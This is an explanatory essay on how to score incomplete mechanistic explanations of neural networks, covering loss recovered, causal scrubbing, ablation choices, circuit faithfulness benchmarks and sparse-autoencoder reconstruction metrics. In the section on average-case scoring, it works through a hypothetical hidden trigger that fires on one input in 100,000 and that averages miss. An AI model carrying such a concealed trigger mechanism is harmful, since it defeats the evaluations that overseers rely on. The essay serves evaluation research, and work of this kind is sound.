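# How to score a partial explanation of a neural network

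## What a score for an incomplete explanation has to do

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that might come next. For each input, the network's layers compute intermediate numbers called activations. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which measures how bad the model's output is on an input. The usual loss for a language model is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.0 means a probability of about 37%, and a loss of 5.0 means one below 1%. A model's overall loss is an average, so it depends on the input distribution, meaning the inputs it is measured on and the probability of each.

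Developers design the process that trains a neural network, but they do not write the procedure the network learns, and they do not need to understand it (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out that procedure after training. They break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. They hope to end up with an explanation, meaning a claim about how a network's internal parts produce a stated behaviour, precise enough to test.

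A much-studied example is indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Given "Afterwards, Anna and Tom went to the park. Tom gave a ring to", the model usually continues with "Anna". Wang and colleagues explained this behaviour with a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that is supposed to carry it out. Their circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Roughly, some heads use the repetition of one name to steer later heads away from it, and the later heads copy the other name to the output. The standard test of a circuit is ablation, in which researchers replace the signals from everything outside the circuit with zero, with their mean, or with their values on another input, and check whether the circuit still answers as the full model does.

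### Why explanations of large models stay incomplete

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives several reasons why explanations of this kind are incomplete. An analysis may find one causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour, which makes it hard to tell whether the known pathway would be enough alone. Most methods for finding circuits explain the choice of a single token, but much of the behaviour people worry about unfolds over many tokens. Compute is also a constraint, since training one kind of simplified stand-in network for a model with 9 billion parameters can take thousands of GPU-hours. Finally, any translation from distributed arithmetic into terms a person can follow loses information, and it is unclear how much, because measuring the loss would require the understanding that is missing.

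Even explanations of small networks can be incomplete. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues published an explanation of how small networks learn group operations, which are rules for combining mathematical objects, such as performing one rotation after another. A year later, Stander and colleagues argued that it was incomplete and proposed a different one. Wu and colleagues then showed that both were incomplete.

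Two of the large industrial teams have stopped treating complete understanding as their main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team described moving from ambitious reverse engineering to solving practical problems. Lindsey (2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update*, towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. If interpretability informs safety decisions in the next few years, it will probably be through partial explanations, and someone will have to judge how good they are.

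### The average-case and worst-case standards

The average-case standard judges an explanation by its mean error over the input distribution, and the worst-case standard by its largest error on any allowed input. These two errors can differ a lot for the same circuit. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compared the IOI circuit's output with the full model's on a million pairs, each made of an input and a second input that supplied the replacement signals. The paper measured error by KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The mean was 5.15 and the largest value found was 14.64.

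The case for looking at the largest errors is that attackers and optimisation processes are good at finding edge cases, so anyone who wants guarantees from a circuit needs an explanation that holds on all inputs. This seems right about what a guarantee requires, but the largest error is a poor score for work in progress because it does not fall until the last large failure is fixed. If missing any one of ten mechanisms causes an equally large error, a researcher who has found nine may get the same score as one who has found none.

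No one can measure the largest error on a large model by trying every input, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10^94 different 20-token prompts. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) could run every input only because their small network picked the largest of four integers between 0 and 63, which gives about 17 million cases. Four was the longest sequence for which they found this feasible.

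Beyond that size, one needs an argument about untested inputs, and it has to cover whatever the explanation leaves out. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit working on AI alignment theory, doubts that this can scale. According to ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, a proof must allow for every way parts of the network might interact, including ways incidental to the behaviour, and the guarantee weakens with each. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*. They want to use methods from statistical physics to bound the influence of the fine structure that an explanation discards, though this is only a research agenda so far.

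### A trigger on one input in 100,000

The average-case standard has the opposite problem. Suppose a model has an average loss of 1.0, and ablating everything relevant to the behaviour raises the loss to 5.0, the baseline. Suppose also that an explanation is right about everything it mentions but omits one mechanism, which responds to a trigger (such as a particular string of characters) that occurs in one input in 100,000. On those inputs, running only the explained parts adds 10 to the loss, which makes the right token about 22,000 times less probable. On all other inputs, the explained parts match the model exactly.

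The omission adds 10 × 1/100,000 = 0.0001 to the average loss. A common score, loss recovered, is the share of the gap between the baseline and the model's loss that remains closed when only the explained parts work normally. Here it comes to

(5.0 − 1.0001) / (5.0 − 1.0) = 0.999975, or 99.9975%.

In practice, researchers estimate the average by running the model on randomly drawn inputs (Monte Carlo sampling). The chance that 10,000 random inputs all miss the trigger is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90%, and then the measured score is 100%. If the sample includes one triggered input, it raises the sample average by only 0.001, and the score is still 99.975%. To have a 95% chance of drawing the trigger at least once, researchers need about 300,000 inputs.

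Omitting a mechanism can also raise the score above 100%. If the omitted mechanism is harmful, so that the explained parts have a loss 10 lower than the model's on triggered inputs, loss recovered is 100.0025%. The explanation then scores slightly higher than a complete one would, because it leaves out the mechanism a safety team would most want to know about.

Whether a trigger that fires once in 100,000 queries matters depends on how the model is used. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day. If one billion of those daily queries came from the same distribution, the trigger would fire about 10,000 times a day. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that pre-release tests use far fewer queries, often by orders of magnitude. An attacker who knows the trigger can also use it at will,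 however rarely it appears in ordinary queries.

The worst-case score for this explanation is 10. An explanation that fails by 10 on half of all inputs would get the same number.

Something similar, though less extreme, happens with real circuits. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, looked at the prompts on which GPT-2 small gets the IOI task wrong. Under mean ablation, the published circuit had a normalised average score of 0.956, where 1 is a perfect match, and agreed with the model on 99.5% of the prompts the model answered correctly. But it reproduced only 15.2% of the model's errors. Errors are rare on this task (225 in a separate test set of 26,000 prompts), so missing them lowers the average score only slightly. The circuit had left out working parts of the mechanism. When the researchers restored selected missing heads, the share of errors reproduced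 on that test set rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by 0.41 percentage points.

Averages can also hide common failures if the score mostly measures success at the task. For another model, one small circuit preserved 80.3% of the model's correct choices on a set of science questions but 54.4% of its wrong ones, even though errors made up 38% of the examples used to find the circuit.

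### Averaging the behaviour and averaging the error

Discussions often confuse two meanings of "average-case". It can mean that the behaviour under study is an average over inputs, or that we average the explanation's error instead of bounding it.

Write M(x) for the model's loss on input x, and E(x) for the loss when only the explained parts work normally. Three measures of disagreement are then available:

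- the difference between the average of E(x) and the average of M(x), ignoring sign;
- the average over inputs of |E(x) − M(x)|;
- the largest value of |E(x) − M(x)| on any input.

Each is at least as large as the one above it. In the trigger example they are 0.0001, 0.0001 and 10. If we add a second omitted trigger, equally rare, on which the explained parts do better than the model by 10, the average error doubles to 0.0002, but the difference between the averages falls to zero because the two errors cancel. Loss recovered uses the difference between averages, so it is insensitive to errors that cancel as well as to rare events.

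Gross and colleagues prove bounds on a network's expected accuracy, which is an average over all inputs. They treat error as worst-case by assuming that the unexplained parts take whatever values would hurt accuracy most, which they call "pessimal ablation". The resulting bound holds with certainty, but it applies to the average and does not guarantee anything about every input. For example, a proof that a network is right at least 95% of the time does not show what it does on the remaining inputs.

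Averaging the behaviour need not hide rare events. The behaviour in ARC's *Competing with sampling* is the probability that a model's output on a random input counts as catastrophic, which is an average that still measures rare catastrophes. An estimate accurate to well below one in 100,000 would register the trigger in the example above if the detector counted the triggered output as catastrophic.

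The difficulty then lies in the error of the estimate, which ARC also averages, in this case over randomly chosen questions about the network. One of its most advanced results so far, by ARC's own account in 2026, is for a simple type of network, and its error is small on average over random settings of the weights. A trained network's weights are not random, so a method that does well on average over networks could still be badly wrong about the one somebody wants to release.

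### Three demands on a score

The score should improve when a researcher correctly identifies another mechanism, even if much of the network is still unexplained. Worst-case scores usually fail to do this.

A false explanation should not be able to score well. Convincing but false explanations are easy to produce in this field. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reviews reports that several popular methods yield plausible-looking explanations even for randomly initialised networks, which have learned nothing. Scores based on behaviour can also mislead. One such score is faithfulness, which measures how closely the explained part alone reproduces the full model's behaviour under a stated ablation. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) describes automated searches in which faithfulness was higher for a worse circuit than for a better one the search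 had already found.

An incomplete explanation can be true, but it easily becomes false. The explanation in the trigger example correctly describes every mechanism it mentions. It becomes false when someone adds that nothing else matters, and safety decisions tend to depend on that added claim.

The score should also suit the decision it is used for. An average may be enough for an engineer choosing which of two common bugs to fix first. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know about failures too rare to affect an average, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) singles out the internal pathway that is active only on unusual or adversarial prompts. Barez and colleagues imagine a team that reports finding no deception circuit after examining 30% of a model's computations. They advise stating the coverage with the claim, for instance that no such circuit was found among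 the components with the top 10% of attribution scores. That is honest, but the company still would not know what the other components do.

These demands pull against each other, and the existing rules settle the conflict in different ways. They fall into eight families.

- In intervention experiments, researchers disable everything outside the explanation and measure how much of the behaviour survives, often as loss recovered.
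- Reconstruction scores measure how closely a simplified description, such as a sum of a few learned features, reproduces the network's activations.
- Some tests use cases in which the better explanation is already known and check whether a score ranks it first.
- Adversarial evaluation searches for the inputs on which an explanation fails worst and reports the size of those failures.
- Proof-based scores ask how strong a guarantee about the model one can derive from the explanation, and how long the proof is.
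- Surprise accounting adds up, in bits, the surprise in the explanation and the surprise left in the behaviour once the explanation is given.
- Mechanistic estimates predict a model's average behaviour from its weights and structure, and researchers compare their accuracy with that of random sampling at the same computing cost.
- Task-based tests measure whether people or automated systems do better at a safety task, such as finding a hidden flaw, when they have the explanation.

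## Intervention experiments and the share of loss recovered

Before 2022, researchers who tested an explanation by ablation usually designed the test themselves. They might remove the parts they thought important and check that the model got worse, or remove other parts and check that it did not. This left a lot to judgment and made results hard to compare. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) proposed deriving the test mechanically from the explanation and scoring the whole explanation with one number. The full procedure never became common, but many current circuit papers use close variants of its score, loss recovered, and these variants have several of the same weaknesses.

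### Causal scrubbing step by step

A causal scrubbing hypothesis consists of two graphs and a matching between them. The first graph represents the model's computation, with a node for each step and arrows showing which steps feed into which. The second is the researcher's simpler account of what those steps compute. The matching pairs each node of the second graph with a node of the first. The hypothesis implies that any unmatched part of the model does not matter for the behaviour.

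Redwood Research gives the example of a network that takes three numbers. Components A, B and C feed into D, which gives the answer. According to the hypothesis, A checks whether the first number is above 3, B does the same for the second, D checks whether at least one of those two numbers passed, and C and the third number don't matter. If this is right, A's activation on (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number is above 3 in both. C's activation should be interchangeable with its activation on any other input.

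The procedure makes every swap of this kind at once, working backwards from the output:

1. Draw a random input and its correct answer, say (5, 6, 7) and "true". The loss at the end depends on how well the network predicts this answer.
2. For D, draw another input on which the "at least one above 3" check gives the same result. (2, 9, 1) will do.
3. For A, draw an input that agrees with (2, 9, 1) on whether the first number is above 3, such as (1, 0, 8). For B, draw a separate input that agrees on the second number, such as (0, 5, 3). For C, draw anything.
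4. Inside A, keep the first number, 1, and take the other two from yet another random input. Treat B the same way, keeping its second number.
5. Run the network on this patchwork, record the loss, and start again with new draws.

The scrubbed loss is the average loss over many runs. If the hypothesis is right, it should be close to the model's ordinary loss, even though a single run may mix many inputs (up to 51 for one of Redwood's hypotheses).

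Failing this test is stronger evidence against a hypothesis than passing it is in favor. If a hypothesis is true and complete, the swaps it permits do not raise the loss, so a large rise shows that something is wrong or missing. But a false hypothesis can also permit swaps that happen not to raise the loss.

### Zero, mean and resampling ablation

Causal scrubbing always uses resampling ablation, which replaces a signal with its value on another input. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues explain this choice in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*. When researchers say that a component does not matter, they usually mean that its output carries no information about the current input that the behaviour needs. The network might still work less well with the component deleted, since later layers may depend on the signal having roughly its usual size.

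Zero ablation is closer to a test of deleting the component. Mean ablation can also set a component to a value it never produces, even though it seems gentler. If a component outputs +1 on half of all inputs and −1 on the other half, its mean is 0. Training did not determine how later layers respond to a 0 there, so the ablation can make the component look more or less important than it is.

Chan and colleagues describe a hypothetical network that normally relies on modules M1 and M2. Modules were randomly switched off during training, so the network learned to use M3 whenever M2 is off. Zero ablation of M2 therefore barely hurts performance, which makes M2 look irrelevant. Resampling keeps M2 active but replaces its output with its output on a different input, so performance drops as it should.

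They call this example somewhat unrealistic, but the IOI circuit has backups of a similar kind, and resampling does not fully deal with them. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, took the heads that normally copy the right name to the output and replaced their signals with those from an alternative prompt. The measured effect was only 0.14, because backup heads took over. Doing the same to the backups had an effect of 0.74, so the backups looked more important than the heads they back up. When the researchers also held downstream components at their normal values to stop them compensating, the order reversed, with effects of 1.16 for the main heads and 0.60 for the backups.

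Resampling results also depend on the dataset that supplies the other inputs. If two features always occur together in that dataset, causal scrubbing cannot distinguish a detector of one from a detector of the other, so a hypothesis that names the wrong feature passes. This matters for safety, where the concern is often about inputs in which one of two features that usually occur together occurs without the other.

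Researchers have not settled on one type of ablation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, offers zero replacement and two kinds of mean replacement. It combines six types of evaluation because earlier work found that changing the ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods.

### The formula and its baseline

To put scrubbed losses on a common scale, the Redwood team used

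loss recovered = (baseline loss − scrubbed loss) / (baseline loss − model loss).

A hypothesis scores 100% if scrubbing leaves the average loss unchanged and 0% if the scrubbed model does no better than the baseline. For the baseline, the team ran the full model normally but shuffled the correct answers among the inputs. They chose this baseline because they wanted to explain why the model makes the guesses it does, and someone who knew nothing about that could only propose that the model's outputs are unrelated to its inputs. Scrubbing under that hypothesis gives the same loss as shuffling the answers.

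Chan and colleagues warn that the percentage of loss recovered is not very meaningful as a fraction and call it "an arithmetic aid" for comparing losses. It can fall below zero.

Their study of a bracket checker shows why the warning is needed. The model is a small transformer (the type of network behind language models) that reads a string of brackets and decides whether it is balanced. The team hypothesized that two attention heads check that the string starts with an opening bracket and has equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that the nesting never goes wrong. They then added claims about how the heads get this information. The table compares the results with a constant guess that gives every string a 26% chance of being balanced, the frequency in the data.

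| | Loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Details of the two counting heads | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
| Details of the nesting head | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| Both sets of details | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |
| Constant guess | 0.573 | 87% | 74% |
| Shuffled answers | 4.30 | 0% | 61% |

Despite the 72% score, the scrubbed model's loss of 1.22 is more than twice the 0.573 loss of a constant guess that ignores the brackets. The constant guess would itself score 87%. With that guess as the baseline, the hypothesis would score (0.573 − 1.22) / (0.573 − 0.0003), or about −113%.

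The model is nearly always very confident, and scrubbing preserves its confidence, so every wrong answer adds a lot to the loss. Rescaling its probabilities would probably bring the loss below that of the constant guess. The accuracy figures support this, since the scrubbed model scores 82% and always answering "unbalanced" scores 74%. But if recovery is measured by accuracy, with shuffled answers still as the baseline, the hypothesis recovers only (82 − 61) / (100 − 61), or 54%. The evidence that the explanation captures something real is good, but the 72% figure is high largely because the baseline's confident wrong answers give it a high loss.

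A hypothesis with a known mistake also scored well in this study. An early version claimed that the two heads checked only for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, omitting the check on the first bracket, and it recovered 88% of the loss. Correcting the mistake raised the score to 93%. The researchers could not have identified the mistake from the 88% score alone.

### Refining a hypothesis about induction

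The score worked better for comparing successive hypotheses, which was its main use in the Redwood team's other study. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* examined the heads responsible for induction in a two-layer language model. Induction is a simple way of predicting text. If "AB" appeared earlier and the text has reached another "A", induction predicts "B".

In an attention head, "queries" and "keys" determine which earlier positions the head reads, and "values" determine what it copies from them. On the standard account, a head in the first layer marks each token with the identity of the token before it. An induction head in the second layer then finds a position whose mark matches the current token and copies the token there. The researchers tested each part of this account separately. The share of loss recovered was 90% for the claim about values, 79% for keys and 51% for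 queries. It fell to 35% when they imposed all the claims at once.

They then revised the hypothesis four times:

| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard account | 35% |
| All first-layer heads contribute, through their average attention to nearby tokens | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 76% |
| Four first-layer heads, left fully intact, feed queries and keys | 91% |
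| For queries, three of those heads act as if they attended only to the current token; keys as in the 76% version | 86% |

The early gains in the score came from finding information that the standard account had left out, such as that the heads compare several tokens, not only one. A score should rise when an explanation improves in this way.

The baseline differed from the one in the bracket study. The team left most of the model working and fed a different text only to the induction heads. This raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the percentages are the shares of that 0.053 increase that each hypothesis recovered. The scrubbed loss was therefore about 0.194 for the standard account and 0.167 for the final one. Against a baseline of 1.160, the same two hypotheses would have scored about 97% and 99%. So comparing the 86% here with the 72% for the bracket checker doesn't show which model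 the team understood better.

In a later review of Redwood Research's post, co-author Buck Shlegeris wrote that he still considered the metric by far the most reasonable one available, but that it makes explanations look bad, in his view because they are unimpressive. The results contributed to Redwood's decision to abandon interpretability research a few months later. Another commenter replied that researchers had applied the method to many tiny models with decent success, and that an explanation of how small networks do modular arithmetic had held up quite well.

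### When errors cancel

Opposite errors can cancel on common inputs as well as on rare triggers, and a plainly false hypothesis can then score 100%. Suppose a model is meant to add three digits and a fourth number that is either +1 or −1 with equal probability. It always outputs the correct sum plus 2, so if its loss is the absolute error, the loss is 2 on every input.

Now take the false hypothesis that the fourth number does not matter. Causal scrubbing replaces that number with one from a random input:

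| True fourth number | Replacement | Share of runs | Scrubbed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 or −1 | The same | 50% | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 25% | 0 |
| −1 | +1 | 25% | 4 |

The average is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 4 = 2, which equals the model's own loss. The hypothesis therefore recovers 100% of the loss whatever the baseline, even though the model uses the fourth number. This cancellation can happen only if the model makes mistakes, because a model with zero loss cannot improve on any input.

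One fix is to compare losses input by input. In the example, the loss changes by 2 in half of the runs, so the average change is 1 and the hypothesis fails. Choosing the worst permitted swap instead of a random one would also expose the failure. But losses can match even when the answers differ. If scrubbing changed every answer from 2 too high to 2 too low, the loss on every input would still be 2, even though every answer had moved by 4.

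Comparing the scrubbed model's outputs with the original's also detects this. The comparison doesn't require correct answers, so researchers can use it on unlabelled data. The usual measure for language models is KL divergence, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses to define faithfulness.

Chan and colleagues considered comparing full outputs but preferred expected loss. Part of a model's output may be noise, and an explanation that had to match the output would need to account for the noise too. Even a randomly initialised network would need an explanation of its arbitrary outputs. That effort could be wasted if the goal is to explain why a model does well on average, perhaps to predict whether it will do well on new data.

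They also pointed out that matching the network's outputs does not show that an explanation's claims about the internals are right. Suppose two components each add 5 to the answer and a third subtracts 5. An explanation that mentions only the first component predicts every output but misses the other two. The IOI circuit contains heads that work against the correct answer in roughly this way.

Their preference makes sense for explaining an average. For a safety decision, comparing outputs seems the better default, because its noise only makes an explanation look worse than it is, whereas cancellation in an average can make a false explanation look perfect.

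A subtler kind of cancellation happens inside the network. When two signals are positively correlated, resampling them separately makes their sum vary less. If that variation was hurting the model, removing the correlation lowers the loss. In the bracket study, resampling one more part of the network independently at each position raised a hypothesis's score from 77% to 81%, an increase the team considered unjustified. Redwood suggested exposing such omissions by letting an adversary add the details that would change a hypothesis's score most.

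### The explanation that keeps everything

The easiest way to recover all of the loss is to claim that the whole model matters. This hypothesis rules out every swap that could change the model's output, so the scrubbed loss equals the model loss and the formula gives 100% for any model, behaviour and baseline. The claim is true but uninformative. An explanation that keeps all but a handful of components is barely more informative and will usually score almost as well.

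Loss recovered tends to fall as an explanation becomes more specific, because a specific claim permits more swaps. At the end of the induction study, for example, the team preferred the version that scored 86% to the one that scored 91%, because it replaced intact heads with a definite claim about what they do. Chan and colleagues say they prefer more specific explanations, other things being equal, but they did not try to define specificity.

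For circuits, size is an obvious substitute. Researchers can count the components or connections a circuit keeps and judge its performance relative to that number. *MechRL* (2026), for example, compares circuits at matched faithfulness and prefers the smaller one. Sparse autoencoders have the same trade-off, because a dictionary that uses more features can usually recover more of the loss.

Size is a crude measure of how much someone has explained. A circuit with 200 connections identifies where a computation happens, but it would get the same score if nobody knew what any of the connections did. A causal scrubbing hypothesis can also include claims about what information each part carries, and the swaps test those claims. Circuit scores mostly don't test such claims, but they are much easier to compute for large models.

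### Faithfulness in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

*MIB* (2025), short for Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, built size into a standard test of circuits. Its faithfulness score has nearly the same form as loss recovered:

faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)).

Here m measures performance on a task, typically as how much higher the model rates the right answer than a wrong one. Researchers compute m(nothing) by replacing every component's signals with their values on an alternative prompt, and m(circuit) by replacing only the signals outside the circuit. If m is 3 for the full model, −1 with all signals replaced and 2 for the circuit, faithfulness is (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.75.

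A method submitted to the benchmark supplies circuits of several sizes, or a ranking of components from which to build them. Two scores summarise the curve of faithfulness against the proportion of the model kept. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, so higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, so lower is better. Every method has a faithfulness of 1 when the whole model is kept, so a method gains no advantage over others by keeping everything.

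The penalty for size is mild, however. A method that recovers nothing until its circuit contains 10% of the model, and everything from there on, has a CPR of about 0.90. One that needs only 1% has a CPR of about 0.99, so making the circuit ten times as large lowers the score by about 0.09.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues proposed the circuit recognition score for this reason. It averages faithfulness over a logarithmic scale of circuit sizes, so that going from 1% to 2% of the model counts as much as going from 25% to 50%, and it does not reward faithfulness above 1. They compare two curves for the same model and task. The early curve shows some recovery even with the smallest circuits, while the late curve stays at zero until about 1% of the model and then rises above 1. The late curve does better on CPR, by 1.01 to 0.94, and slightly better on CMD. The early curve does better on the new score,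 by 0.76 to 0.59.

Overshooting means that the circuit's output favours the right answer more strongly than the full model's does, often because the circuit omits components that make that answer less likely. Overshooting raises the CPR score but worsens the CMD score, so the choice of metric can decide which method ranks higher. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared their method, JuntaLearner, with an earlier one, Matryoshka Attribution, on 12 combinations of model and task. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshooting. On 1 − CMD, summed over the 12 combinations, JuntaLearner scored 9.1 and Matryoshka Attribution scored 1.0.

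CMD is the better of the two for learning what the model does, since a circuit that outperforms its model has left something out. Still, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that a 2025 competition based on the benchmark scored circuits by the area under the faithfulness curve. *Mechanistic Circuit Identification for Controllable Data Generation* (2026) uses a variant that takes the absolute value of the circuit's effect, so that harmful effects count as much as helpful ones. This suits a study of total influence, but it no longer distinguishes a circuit that helps from one that hurts.

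Errors can still cancel across prompts in CMD, because the standard formula averages performance before taking the ratio. If the full effect is the same size on every prompt, and a circuit recovers 150% of it on half of the prompts and 50% on the other half, the circuit's faithfulness is exactly 1 and CMD shows no error.

Some researchers compute recovery for each prompt and report the median. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that grade other models' outputs. In 21 of 25 combinations of model and task, 200 connections or fewer recovered nearly all of the effect. Using the median prevents extreme values on different prompts from offsetting each other, but the median could be perfect even if the circuit failed completely on 49% of the prompts.

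Feldhus and colleagues also tried random sets of connections, which recovered almost nothing. Other 2026 papers include similar checks, and in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* all 75 circuits beat 100 random sets of the same size. Beating random sets rules out the possibility that any set of that size would score as well, but it is an easy test to pass. A circuit that contains half of the real mechanism would normally pass it too. Faithfulness also doesn't reliably identify the better of two serious candidates, as the misrankings in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* show.

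### Removing the circuit instead of keeping it

A circuit can have high faithfulness without being necessary for the behaviour, because backups elsewhere in the model may produce the same behaviour when the circuit is removed. A team that wanted to remove a dangerous capability could disable a perfectly faithful circuit and find the capability still there.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore report a second score, which they call kill:

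kill = (m(model) − m(model without the circuit)) / (m(model) − m(nothing)).

The kill score equals 1 when removing the circuit does as much damage as replacing everything. A method could get a high kill score by picking components that the model uses for many tasks, so a third score, net, subtracts the average damage that the same removal does to other tasks. On one model, a widely used method called EAP-IG matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three, meaning that removing those circuits did more damage, on average, to the other tasks than to the task they were supposed to explain.

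Methods also tend to do best on the score that resembles their training objective. Matryoshka Attribution is trained by replacing everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness score does, and JuntaLearner is trained by replacing the circuit itself, as the kill score does. Across 15 combinations of model and task, Matryoshka Attribution did better than JuntaLearner's default settings on faithfulness in eight, while JuntaLearner did better on kill in 12 and on net in 13. High faithfulness is therefore weaker evidence for a circuit when the method that found it was optimising faithfulness.

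## Reconstruction measurements and the fraction of variance explained

A circuit lists components such as attention heads, but one head or neuron often has several unrelated functions, so the list may reveal little about what the model is computing. Many researchers therefore first translate the activations into features, which they hope correspond to single concepts, and build their explanations from those. The translation is never exact, and reconstruction scores measure how much of the original activations is lost.

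The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, describe the basic version. An encoder turns an activation x, which is a list of numbers, into a much longer list z with one entry per feature:

z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most entries of z are zero. A decoder then multiplies each feature's fixed direction by its entry in z and sums the results to give the reconstruction x̂ = W_dec z + b. Training minimises the squared distance between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the entries in z, which keeps the number of active features low. A transcoder has a similar form, but it takes the input of an MLP (multilayer perceptron, the part of a transformer layer that processes each position in the text separately) and predicts the MLP's output.

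### Turning squared error into a fraction

Squared error has no natural scale, so researchers compare it with the error of a trivial guess. Someone who had to describe every activation with the same vector would do best with the mean, x̄. The total squared error of that guess is the variance, V = Σ‖x − x̄‖², and the dictionary's total is R = Σ‖x − x̂‖². The fraction of variance explained is the share of the first error that the dictionary removes:

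(V − R) / V = 1 − R/V.

The fraction of variance explained has the same form as loss recovered, with the mean as the baseline. Its advantage over loss recovered is that errors on different inputs cannot cancel, because squared errors are never negative.

The choice of denominator can change the result a lot. *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the formula above for evaluation, while *The Geometric Wall* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) divides the error by the squared length of the activation. Suppose the mean activation has a squared length of 900, the variance around it is 100, and the dictionary leaves an error of 20. The fraction of variance explained is 80%. With the average squared length of 1,000 as the denominator, the score rises to 98%, but guessing the mean every time would already score 90%.

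Any such score also needs to be reported with the number of active features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct everything perfectly with one active feature per token, by having a separate feature for every possible activation. Such a dictionary would explain as little as a circuit that includes the whole model.

### A direction with 0.1% of the variance

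Variance adds up across perpendicular directions, so a dictionary's score for each direction is proportional to how much the activations vary along it, regardless of how much the model uses that direction.

Suppose the total variance is 1,000. Two directions have a variance of 450 each and no effect on the output. A third direction is +1 on half of the inputs and −1 on the other half, so its variance is 1, or 0.1% of the total. Later layers use its sign to determine whether the network answers a request or refuses it. The other 99 directions also have a variance of 1 each and affect the wording of the output.

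| What the dictionary reproduces | Variance explained | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except the answer-or-refuse direction | 99.9% | The model no longer knows whether to refuse |
| Only the two largest directions | 90% | The same, and the wording suffers too |
| Everything except the two largest directions | 10% | None |

The score ranks these dictionaries in almost exactly the wrong order. It does even worse with rare features. If a trigger moves the activation by 10 units on one input in 100,000, its variance is about 100 × 1/100,000 = 0.001. Missing it would reduce the variance explained by one millionth of the total.

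Real models also have high-variance directions that barely affect the output. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, describes a case from Braun and colleagues in which an ordinary sparse autoencoder used 593 features for a cluster around one such direction. Resampling that direction hardly changed the model's output, except at the first token. Braun and colleagues also trained a dictionary to preserve the model's output and its later activations, and it used only two features for the same cluster. With the same number of active features, it caused less than 45% of the loss increase that the ordinary autoencoder caused. But preserving behaviour is not a complete substitute for reconstructing activations. Training on the output alone gave different features with each random starting point, and the reconstructions could produce the right output through different computations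 in the model.

### Splicing the reconstruction into the model

The standard companion score, loss recovered, measures behaviour directly. Researchers replace the activations at one layer with their reconstructions, run the remaining layers as usual and record the loss. They then compute the score against a baseline in which they replace the same activations with something uninformative.

*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) and *VASAE* (2026) both use zero as the replacement. Between layers, a transformer keeps all its intermediate results for a position in one vector, called the residual stream. Setting that vector to zero erases nearly everything the model has computed about the text at that position, so the loss becomes very high. Such a bad baseline makes the scores look good, as the shuffled answers did in the bracket study.

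Suppose the model's loss is 2.0 and zeroing the activations raises it to 12.0. A dictionary that raises the loss to 2.2 recovers (12.0 − 2.2) / (12.0 − 2.0) = 98%. One that raises it to 3.0 still recovers 90%, although an increase of 1.0 cuts the typical probability of the right token by nearly two-thirds. *SharedSAE* instead uses the mean activation as the baseline, which is usually less destructive. If that baseline gave a loss of 7.0, the two dictionaries would score 96% and 80%.

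Gao and colleagues objected to the zero baseline and proposed converting the loss into training compute. Their method measures the loss with the reconstruction spliced in, finds the compute needed to train an ordinary model to the same loss, and divides this by the compute used to train the real model. They trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. Its reconstruction recovered 98.2% of the loss against zero ablation, but the resulting loss was that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

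Both figures can be true because a large cut in compute may raise the loss only slightly. In the example above, suppose each tenfold cut in compute adds 0.2 to the loss. The dictionary with a loss of 2.2 then corresponds to 10% of the compute, and the one with a loss of 3.0 corresponds to 0.001%, even though it scores 90% against zeroing.

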